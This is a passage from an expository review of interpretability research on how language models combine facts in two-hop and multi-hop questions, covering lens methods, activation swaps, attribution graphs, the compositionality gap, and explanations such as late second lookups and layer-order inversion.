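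A correlation between curvature and type of task also doesn't show that curvature contributes to the answer. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge this and propose activation patching as the next step. But patching can't change curvature alone, because the turning angle is calculated from the updates two layers add, and changing the angle requires changing those updates. If replacing an update changed the model's answer from "Tokyo" to "Rome", the content of the update would explain the result, and the angle might have no effect of its own. A more informative test would compare prompts with the same number of tokens and nearly the same words, only some of which require an extra reasoning step, and check whether curvature still differs.

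Researchers also measure paths across the tokens of a written solution instead of across layers. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, measured how many dimensions such paths occupy in three Qwen 2.5 models on 86 mathematics problems. The measure separated harder from easier problems with a score of 0.90 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But harder problems tend to need longer solutions, which give the path more opportunities to reach new directions. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) therefore controls for length by removing the part of each path measure that solution length predicts and by comparing solutions of similar length.

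If longer or more curved paths reflected more steps of reasoning, models should use more of their depth on questions with more hops. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found no evidence of this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Layers in the second half of these models contributed much less than those in the first half, and skipping them had a much smaller effect on later computation and on the output.

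## Whether the intermediate answer is computed and used

A model that completes "The capital of the country where sushi originated is" with "Tokyo" may have identified Japan and then looked up its capital, or it may have reached the answer another way.

### Three routes to the answer

In a two-step lookup, the model represents the bridge entity, Japan, in its vectors and then retrieves Japan's capital. A direct association links "sushi" and "capital" to "Tokyo", perhaps because sushi and Tokyo often appear together in the training text. With parallel clues, one part of the model adds "Japanese" to the final vector while another adds "capital city", and "Tokyo" scores highest because it fits both.

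*Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) illustrates two kinds of direct association with a question about the first letter of a banana's color. The model may have stored "first letter of the color" as a single attribute of bananas, just as Ravfogel and colleagues' construction stores the answers to whole chains of relations in the subject's vector. Or the words "banana", "color" and "letter" may each make "y" more likely, without the model computing "yellow".

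The routes predict different results when researchers read or replace words in the model's middle layers.

| Test | Two-step lookup | Direct association | Parallel clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is "Japan" readable? | Yes | Possibly, but the answer does not depend on it | Yes, at least as "Japanese" |
| Answer after "Italy" replaces "Japan" | Rome | Tokyo | Rome |
| Answer after "Rome" replaces "Tokyo" in the same layers | Tokyo | Rome, if the model has already recalled Tokyo | Rome |

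Decoding "Japan" from the vector at "sushi" is only weak evidence that the model uses it to answer the question, because subject enrichment may add "Japan" to that vector whatever the question is. Replacing "Japan" can rule out a pure direct association between "sushi" and the answer, but a further test is needed to tell whether the model looks up the answer from "Japan" or combines parallel clues.

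Whether a model computes the intermediate answer or recalls the final answer directly matters for correcting its knowledge. If a country moved its capital, researchers could edit the stored fact about that country. Yang and colleagues point out that this edit would not change the answers to two-hop questions if the model recalls those answers directly. They also expect models to combine several routes to an answer, so the experiments can at best show how much each route contributes.

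### Predicting answers from candidate countries

Correlations provide the weakest evidence. Shalev and colleagues studied two Llama 2 models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with 6,547 questions of 14 types about celebrities' countries of birth, such as the country's calling code. They used the logit lens to read the scores of 117 countries from a middle layer, which gives a vector a. They then fitted a matrix Q to predict b, the scores of the possible answers in the final layer:

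b ≈ Qa

Q depends on the type of question but not on the celebrity. For calling codes, the possible answers are the first digits 1 to 9, so Q has nine rows and 117 columns.

From about two thirds of the way through the models, the country scores explained on average more than half of the variance in the final scores. For calling codes in Llama 2 13B, they explained 86 percent. On average, they also predicted the final scores better than the answers' own scores in the same layer, although for calling codes the country scores provided 117 predictors and the answers' scores only nine.

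A good fit does not show that the model computes the answer from the country. Q has a separate column for every country, so it can store any table of countries and answers. Each type of question has about four celebrities per country, so the regression can learn France's calling code from one French celebrity and apply it to another.

Shalev and colleagues propose that the model works on several candidates at once. In the banana example, the middle layers raise the scores of several colors, and later layers replace them with letters. The order tends to stay the same, so if the colors rank yellow, brown, green, the letters rank y, b, g. The researchers argue that this would be a strange coincidence if "yellow" and "y" were separate attributes of a banana. For countries, however, parallel clues could produce the same pattern. If a celebrity's vector is associated mostly with France and slightly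 with Belgium, "France" will outrank "Belgium" and "Paris" will outrank "Brussels", even if the model never looks up a capital.

Questions about invented people are a better test for direct associations. Shalev and colleagues made up 100 names, asked all 14 types of question about each, and applied the matrices fitted on real celebrities. The predictions still explained more than 30 percent of the variance on average, and 61 percent for calling codes in Llama 2 13B. A model can't have memorized the calling code for someone who doesn't exist, although a French-sounding name could suggest both France and its code. The researchers acknowledge that none of these experiments tested causality.

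### Small changes toward the bridge entity

Yang and colleagues tested causality, but only for very small changes. They used 45,595 two-hop questions of 52 types and three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

They first tested whether a description makes the model recall the bridge entity. For "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they applied the logit lens at the end of the song title and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They compared this with the value from a prompt that named a different song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or a different relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model did not connect the description with the singer, the original prompt would give the higher value about half the time.

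They then tested whether strengthening "Stevie Wonder" makes the model treat the two-hop question more like the simple question "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Let x be the vector at the end of the song title after some layer, R(x) the score of the bridge entity, and C(x) the similarity between the model's next-word probabilities for the two questions. They moved x in the direction that raises R fastest and calculated how C begins to change:

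d/dα C(x + α∇R(x)) at α = 0, which equals ∇C(x) · ∇R(x)

A result is positive if slightly strengthening the model's representation of "Stevie Wonder" makes the two sets of probabilities more alike. In a network with random weights, about half the results were positive. The table shows the highest share of positive results in any layer.

| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity stronger than with a different song | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
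| Bridge entity stronger than with a different relation | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Strengthening the bridge entity makes the answers more alike | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models recalled the bridge entity more reliably, but they were no better at using it. In the 7B model, both steps succeeded for at most 46 percent of questions when the comparison prompt named a different song, against 25 percent expected by chance.

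The averages combine types of question with very different results. For questions about the national anthem of the country that a given president leads, both steps succeeded in 66 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model and the comparison. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types exceeded 64 percent, the rate expected if each step succeeded independently 80 percent of the time.

Choosing the best layer for each test makes these figures higher than they would be at a typical layer. The 71 percent in the 7B model comes from the last layer, whose output at the song title can no longer affect the prediction at "is". The derivative shows only the direction of a tiny change, so it doesn't measure how much the answer depends on the bridge entity. On the other hand, Yang and colleagues examined one layer at a time and may have missed effects that build up over several. A model that used parallel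 clues would also pass both tests, because strengthening its representation of "Stevie Wonder" would make anything it associates with him more likely, including his mother.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a single answer in much more detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers drew an attribution graph for this prompt using a replacement model they had built, in which 30 million trained features take the place of the MLP neurons. The graph includes error nodes for whatever the features miss.

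They then grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" both contribute to "say Austin", which raises the score of the answer.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by suppressing groups of features in Claude itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital.

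In the most direct test, researchers suppressed the model's "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Features for some places that are not US states also worked, but the researchers had to activate them more strongly.

A direct association from Dallas to Austin can't explain this result by itself, but Lindsey and colleagues report that the model uses this shortcut alongside the two-step route for this prompt. The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes, because a strong enough "California" signal could override it. The example is also a favorable one, since the researchers say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

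In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar structure in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without training a replacement model. They worked with the model's own MLP neurons, the numbers an MLP layer computes before multiplying by its last matrix. To estimate a neuron's contribution, they multiplied its activation by the derivative of the output scores with respect to that activation. They modified the derivatives as the R-lens does and also held the attention weights fixed.

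For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5 percent of the combined score of the model's top five words. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Texas" group had only two neurons. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model again named capitals of other states.

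In most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". According to its automatically generated description, this neuron responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. If the model only associated Dallas directly with Austin, there would be no obvious reason for it to switch to "Texas".

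Some neurons don't match the name of their group. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons to words that end in "un". The researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand and chose the factor for each group. The experiment therefore shows that small groups of neurons can control the answer, but not that these neurons are enough to compute it.

### Replacing the spider with an ant

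*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the same kind of test to many questions. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens coordinates of "spider" and "ant" at every position, the top answer changed from "8" to "6".

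They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the bridge entity. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fits the replacement ranked first. It succeeded for 54 percent of the questions in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If the model had used only a direct association, the swap would not have changed its answer. Failed swaps are harder to interpret, because either a direct association or a lens vector that captures only part of the concept can cause them.

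A successful swap shows that the bridge entity can change the answer, but not that the model needs it. To test this more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was already about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all the two-hop questions correctly, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when they removed the vectors over the widest range of layers. Its performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed.

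The damage also lowered performance on trivia questions, translation and summarization, so it was not specific to combining two facts. On mathematics problems, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This fits the idea that written intermediate steps partly replace the ones a model would otherwise have to hold in its vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues also repeated their experiment on two-hop questions, again splitting each concept's vector into a lens part and a remainder. To build the vector for China, for example, they averaged activations from prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all bridge entities. The lens part, a sum of 25 lens vectors, explained about 10 to 15 percent of the variance. The table shows how often swapping each part between two entities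 produced the intended answer on 90 questions.

| What the researchers exchanged | Intended answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two names | 60% |
| Lens part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held at its original values | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers held the lens part at its original values so that later layers couldn't use the remainder to write the new entity back into it. The drop from 28 to 6 percent suggests that the remainder has its effect mainly through this rewriting. But holding the lens part fixed also keeps the original entity at full strength, which works against the new one, so the 6 percent may understate the effect the remainder can have.

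### The parallel-clues objection

In a commentary on the Anthropic study, Nanda says the main alternative explanation for the swap results in two-hop questions is that the model combines parallel clues. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for "is a capital city", or the two vectors may share a "Frenchness" component. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model could add Frenchness to "capital city" without looking anything up. Replacing "France" would then change the answer because it also replaces part of "Paris".

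A small example shows how well this could imitate a lookup. Suppose that a vector has four coordinates, for "Japanese", "Italian", "country" and "capital", and that the words have these vectors:

| Word | Japanese | Italian | Country | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the sushi question, the model adds a Japanese clue and a capital clue, which gives h = (1, 0, 0, 1). The dot products are 2 for "Tokyo", 1 for "Japan", 1 for "Rome" and 0 for "Italy", so the model answers "Tokyo". The coordinates of h with respect to "Japan" and "Italy" are 2/3 and −1/3. Swapping them subtracts one "Japan" vector from h and adds one "Italy" vector:

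(1, 0, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0, 1)

The result is exactly the vector for "Rome", so the swap worked even though the model has no stored fact about either country's capital.

However, swapping "Tokyo" and "Rome" also adds (−1, 1, 0, 0) to h. The two swaps have the same effect even in an earlier layer, where the model has added only the Japanese clue. If the model uses parallel clues, swapping the countries and swapping the capitals should therefore work equally well at every layer. In a two-step lookup, swapping the capitals should do little until the model has retrieved "Tokyo", and swapping the countries should do little afterward.

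Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5, using questions for which the swaps succeeded. They were concerned that the vector for "spider" might already contain some of "8". Swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, as we would expect from a lookup. (The next section covers what happens when the steps come too late.)

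Nanda finds this reply largely convincing and thinks parallel clues are unlikely to be a general explanation. But in the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate on some of the prompts Nanda examined, so the objection still has some force for those prompts.

The depth test also depends on the lens representing both words equally well. If its vectors for answers were less accurate in the middle layers than those for intermediates, swapping the answer would take effect later even if the model used parallel clues. The median may also hide individual questions for which the two swaps take effect at the same depth.

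Questions about single facts give some indirect evidence that clues alone are not enough. Linear maps of relations also add up two clues, one from the country and one from the relation, and Rohweder and colleagues' map produced only 12 of 22 capitals that the model knew. A better linear map might produce more of them.

The same swap of "France" for "China" works for several kinds of question, but this does not show that the model computes the specific country as an intermediate answer, because a general "Chineseness" could combine with "language" as easily as with "capital".

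Intermediates that share no obvious meaning with the answer are more informative. In one example from the Anthropic study, the prompt lists earlier choices between A and B, ending with A. It then states whether the last outcome made the model happy or sad and tells it to consider repeating or switching its choice. At the end of the prompt, the lens shows words such as "repeat" or "switch". Swapping these words reversed the model's choice in both directions. "Switch" can't simply contain part of "B", because it would lead to "A" if the previous choice had been B.

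Another example involves rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens shows "fight" as the planned end of the next line, and the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping the planned "fight" for "light" changes the ending to "morning light". The model chooses "morning" before it reaches the rhyme, so the swap affects the wording before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

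### Three values in one calculation

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because the same number should lead to different answers depending on where it enters the calculation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completes with 49. In the lens, the intermediate value 21 ranked first at around layer 71 of 100. The next intermediate value, 42, followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

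The researchers confirmed this order without using the lens. To replace 21 with another value, they averaged the activations from many prompts in which the first sum has that value, subtracted the average from prompts in which it is 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer. Doing this at around layer 71 changed the answer, but doing it in earlier or later layers had no effect. Replacing 42 worked at around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Each value affected the answer at about the depth where the lens first showed it clearly.

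In Sonnet 4.5, they used lens swaps to test what the model does with each value.

| Swap | Calculation that follows | New top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 replaced by 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 replaced by 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "Doubled" replaced by "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

All three new answers had negligible probability before the swap. Inserting 63 led to 70 or 133 depending on which value it replaced, so a fixed association between 63 and one answer can't explain both results. The later steps of the calculation must have operated on the inserted number.

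The lens does not capture the whole calculation. Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to use representations that the lens can't read. Swapping 7 made the expected answer more likely, but not the most likely. In a separate test on simple facts about numbers, none of the 48 swaps succeeded at normal strength. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may process small numbers outside the part of its vectors that the lens reads, or represent them in directions that differ from the lens vectors for number words.

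## Why models that know both facts still miss the combined answer

Suppose one affine map takes a food to its country of origin, and another takes a country to its capital. Applying the first and then the second should take "sushi" to "Tokyo", so combining two facts seems as easy as recalling each one.

### Chaining two affine maps

Let s be the food's vector and c the country's vector. The two maps are

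country = As + a

capital = Bc + b

Putting the first result into the second map gives

B(As + a) + b = BAs + (Ba + b)

This is another affine map, with matrix BA and offset Ba + b. By the same argument, a chain of any length reduces to one matrix and one offset.

But the substitution works only if As + a is the kind of vector that the second map expects. Linear relational embeddings don't meet this condition, because they read the subject after an early or middle layer and return a final-layer vector. For capitals in GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues read the country's vector at layer 3 of 28. The first map therefore returns "Japan" as a word that the model is about to write, while the second needs "Japan" as a subject whose attributes the model can look up. Connecting the two takes a third map, T, from final-layer to middle-layer coordinates:

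capital = B T(As + a) + b

For example, suppose the final layer represents Japan as (1, 0) and Peru as (0, 1), while layer 3 represents Japan as (0, 1) and Peru as (1, 0). The capital map takes layer-3 vectors as input, so it turns (0, 1) into "Tokyo" and (1, 0) into "Lima". For "sushi", the first map returns Japan's final-layer vector, (1, 0), which the capital map turns into "Lima". If T first swaps the coordinates, the capital map returns "Tokyo".

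This mismatch is a deduction from how researchers define the maps, not an experimental result. It depends on two assumptions, that an affine map fits each relation and that the model represents a country differently in the two layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second. It found that the inputs to GPT-J's MLP layers at the subject were much less similar between different layers than within the same layer.

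Writing out "Japan" has the same effect as T, because the model then restarts from that token's embedding. In a single pass, the model could instead add Japan to the vector at "sushi" early on, in a form that later layers can treat as a subject. The swapping experiments suggest that it often does this. The remaining layers must then still be able to look up a capital.

### Accuracy without written steps

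According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2023 for cases where a model answers two simple questions correctly but fails the two-hop question that combines them. The gap has since narrowed in the strongest models but has not closed.

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built questions from largely unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written steps that many models produce before answering.) A model is unlikely to have memorized the answers to such unusual combinations, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Greenblatt also tested the effect of filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem. In the table, the filler is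 a count from 1 to 300 after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7 percent on two hops and 3.9 percent on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning and had to discourage it through the prompt. He put the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated those scores at a bit less than 10 percent.

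A newer model does much better. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, September 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts. Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer. One group of prompts asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and the prompts identify the city in increasingly indirect ways.

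| How the prompt identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| Last national capital along the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Last national capital along the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Einstein's birthplace" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Astra was at least as accurate as Sol on all 24 prompts. Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal, with 20 or 50 samples per prompt, so a difference such as 70 versus 62 percent means little. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also suggests a large improvement, estimating that Astra, without written steps, completes half of the tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes. According to Subramani, earlier models managed only two or three minutes.

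### Missing facts and failed combination

A wrong answer to a two-hop question may mean the model doesn't know one of the facts. Greenblatt ruled this out for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7 percent of the single-fact questions correctly and 96.8 percent of the combined questions when it could reason in writing.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and used a chain only if the model could answer each question in it separately. Versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions, but at most 12 percent of questions with four or more hops.

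The same models did far better when the prompt supplied the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so that memory could not help, and mixed in 16 decoy chains. All three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94 percent of three-hop questions. At six hops, the best model answered only 29 percent correctly. A single pass can therefore perform two or three steps, and the main difficulty is combining facts from memory. One possible reason is that attention can find a fact stated in the prompt by matching a name in many layers, while a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it.

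Small models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably beat the 33.3 percent accuracy expected from guessing.

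Liu and colleagues also separated the two kinds of failure. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops, and sorted the answers of GPT-J and Llama 3 8B into three groups.

| Model and hops | Knows every fact, answers correctly | Knows every fact, answers wrongly | Lacks a fact, answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two | 233 | 298 | 562 |
| GPT-J, three | 133 | 366 | 605 |
| GPT-J, four | 42 | 178 | 460 |
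| Llama 3 8B, two | 609 | 420 | 301 |
| Llama 3 8B, three | 330 | 477 | 451 |
| Llama 3 8B, four | 275 | 397 | 168 |

When GPT-J could recall every fact a question required, it correctly answered 44 percent of two-hop questions and 19 percent of four-hop questions. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 59 and 41 percent under the same condition. Missing knowledge caused most of GPT-J's errors, but Llama 3 8B more often failed to combine facts it could recall, for every number of hops.

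Models can look up two facts side by side and add them, but they have much more trouble using a result as the subject of another lookup. Greenblatt asked models to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent of these sums right (with the question repeated five times), and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0 percent (with filler). When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds only one easy lookup, the scores fell to 7.3 and 36.0 percent.

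Addition can fail too, and the failure is sometimes visible inside the model. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 at filler tokens between the question and the answer. When the model added two facts correctly, the first number tended to appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was absent, so the model had retrieved the facts without combining them.

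Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts failed to combine two of them but could sometimes combine one with a real-world fact. The three explanations below concern facts that models learned in pretraining.

### A second lookup that starts too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) propose in *Hopping Too Late* that models often identify the bridge entity too late to use it. They used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they discarded any question a model could still answer after they removed either the song or the word "performer". They then compared questions a model answered correctly with questions it failed despite knowing both facts.

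"Hopping Too Late" studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". It used Patchscopes, which has the model describe one of its own vectors in words, to find the first layer where each name could be decoded. John Lennon, the bridge entity, typically appeared in early layers at "Imagine", and Yoko Ono, the final answer, in middle or upper layers at "is". In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. For the final answer, the averages were 13.5 and 17.2.

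Biran and colleagues suggest that the early layers contain the facts needed for the first lookup, but that the later layers, where the second lookup happens, may not contain the facts needed for the second. A model could then store the fact that John Lennon married Yoko Ono in its early layers and still be unable to use it after identifying Lennon.

If each fact sat in one randomly chosen layer, and no two facts shared a layer, two facts would be in the right order half of the time, three facts one time in six, and four facts one time in 24. If the model stored every fact twice, in two random layers, the chance would rise to 83 percent for two facts and 52 percent for three. Real models probably don't store facts so neatly, but the example shows why each extra hop would be harder than the last.

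To test their explanation, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The model could then apply its early layers to a vector that might already represent John Lennon. They counted a failed question as repaired if at least one combination of source and target layers produced the correct answer.

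| Model | Failed questions | First layer with bridge entity (correct / failed) | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

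This is a weak test, despite the impressive repair rates, because it gives every question hundreds of chances to succeed. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later source layer and an earlier target layer. If each pair independently had a 0.1 percent chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed for 39 percent of the questions. Real attempts are far from independent, so accidents would repair fewer questions than that, but we would need a comparison with other vectors, perhaps from unrelated questions, to know how many. When the right answer already ranks second, almost any disturbance that weakens the top answer could count as a repair.

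A stricter test would choose one pair of layers using half of the questions and apply it to the other half. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, since only some pairs work. They also report a 100 percent success rate on questions the models had already answered correctly, but this means only that, for each question, at least one re-insertion left the answer intact.

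At the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, most successful re-insertions moved a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the explanation predicts. These successes also show that the mismatch between layers is only partial, because early layers can sometimes use a later vector without conversion.

The timing evidence is mixed. The bridge entity appeared later in failed cases in only four of the six models, and in LLaMA 2 7B the difference was just 0.2 layers. In the four LLaMA models, re-insertion worked at least slightly better at the last token than at the subject. Biran and colleagues take this as a sign that the second lookup is the more common problem.

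### An intermediate answer that wins

To study wrong answers, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, compared how Llama 2 7B ranked three candidate answers to 568 questions about people. They reversed the order of the prompt, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the correct answer is Leopold and the bridge entity is Maria. The correct answer ranked first in 52.3 percent of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4 percent, and the answer to the question without its middle step (Mozart's own spouse, Constanze) in 5.3 percent.

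To find out why the bridge entity so often wins, they developed logit flow, which traces an answer's score back through layers and positions. The method treats the output of each layer as a sum of many small vectors, one for each neuron. If h is the input to a layer and v is one neuron's contribution, the neuron's importance is

log p(answer | h + v) − log p(answer | h)

where p is the probability that results from applying the unembedding matrix to that vector. If adding v raises the probability of "Maria" from 10 to 20 percent, its importance is log 2, or 0.69.

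This works for deep layers, but a neuron in an early layer usually affects the answer indirectly, by activating later ones. Yu and colleagues therefore took the 300 most important neurons in the attention heads and used dot products to measure how strongly each earlier MLP neuron activates them. Summing the results by layer and position shows where the answer comes from.

For single-fact prompts such as "Mozart's mother is", the map shows two rounds of enrichment and extraction. In the first, at "Mozart", the model collects what it knows about the composer. In the second, in deeper layers at "mother" and at the end of the prompt, it uses the relation to select Maria.

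The second round can lead to a wrong answer on the two-hop question. Attention runs only backward, so the vectors at "mother" are the same whether or not "spouse" follows, and in the upper layers they promote "Maria" as the next word. In failed cases, the last token drew more strongly on these vectors than in correct ones. It extracted information about Maria at around layer 28, which left only the last few layers to look up her spouse. That lookup raised the score of "Leopold", but the copied information raised the score of "Maria" more.

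Yu and colleagues regard this as partial support for Biran and colleagues' hypothesis. The second lookup does come late, but it does not fail completely. The intermediate answer, which is already in a form the unembedding matrix can decode, outweighs the second lookup's result. In terms of the affine maps, As + a is in final-layer coordinates, so the model can output it immediately but has difficulty using it as the subject of the second lookup.

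The proposed fix, back attention, lets an early layer read vectors from later layers. The model first runs as usual. A new attention module then computes queries from the early layer's vectors, and keys and values from the later layers' vectors. The model adds the module's output to the early layer's input and reruns the subsequent layers. For the Mozart question, the trained module copied information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last token, as intended.

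Yu and colleagues added the module to layer 6 of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and trained only the module. On two-hop questions, accuracy rose from 11.5 to 47.8 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 3.9 to 34.6 percent in Qwen 2.5 14B. The baseline is the original model without examples or further training, so part of the gain may come from learning the format of the questions or the typical answers. A comparison with an equally large trained module that reads only from its own layer would show how much of the gain comes from reading other layers.

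An experiment with small models avoids this problem because all of them were trained from scratch on the same sums. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8 percent accuracy, a two-layer transformer 92.5 percent, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8 percent. The back-attention model has 56.7 percent as many parameters as the two-layer model, but it runs its layer twice. The result shows that running the same layer again can replace a second layer, at least for adding small numbers.

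### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a model completes one hop after another, the bridge entities should appear in order across its layers, followed by the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on the MQuAKE questions that the models had answered correctly, using Patchscopes at the last tokens of the subject and the question. The table compares the average first layers at which the first bridge entity appeared at the subject and the answer appeared at the end of the question.

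| Model and hops | First bridge entity at the subject | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B, two | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, three | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, four | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared at an earlier layer than the final answer on average, as expected. On three-hop questions, the answer appeared after the first bridge entity but before the second, which reached the subject's vector only at layer 7.41 on average in Llama 3 8B. On four-hop questions in the same model, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this early appearance of the answer layer-order inversion.

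Some researchers conclude that models don't work strictly hop by hop. In their account, early layers recall many related entities at once, including some from later hops, and attention in deeper layers then selects the answer. An answer's probability is a sum over several paths, some going through the bridge entities and others directly from the context to the answer. The model gets a question wrong if its early layers don't recall the later entities strongly enough or its deeper layers don't select the right one.

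The averages support this less clearly than the term "inversion" suggests. The inversion relative to the first bridge entity appears in only one of the six rows, and it shrinks when Liu and colleagues keep only the 10% of generated descriptions most similar to the questions. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer then appears at layer 5.76 on average and the first bridge entity at layer 5.93.

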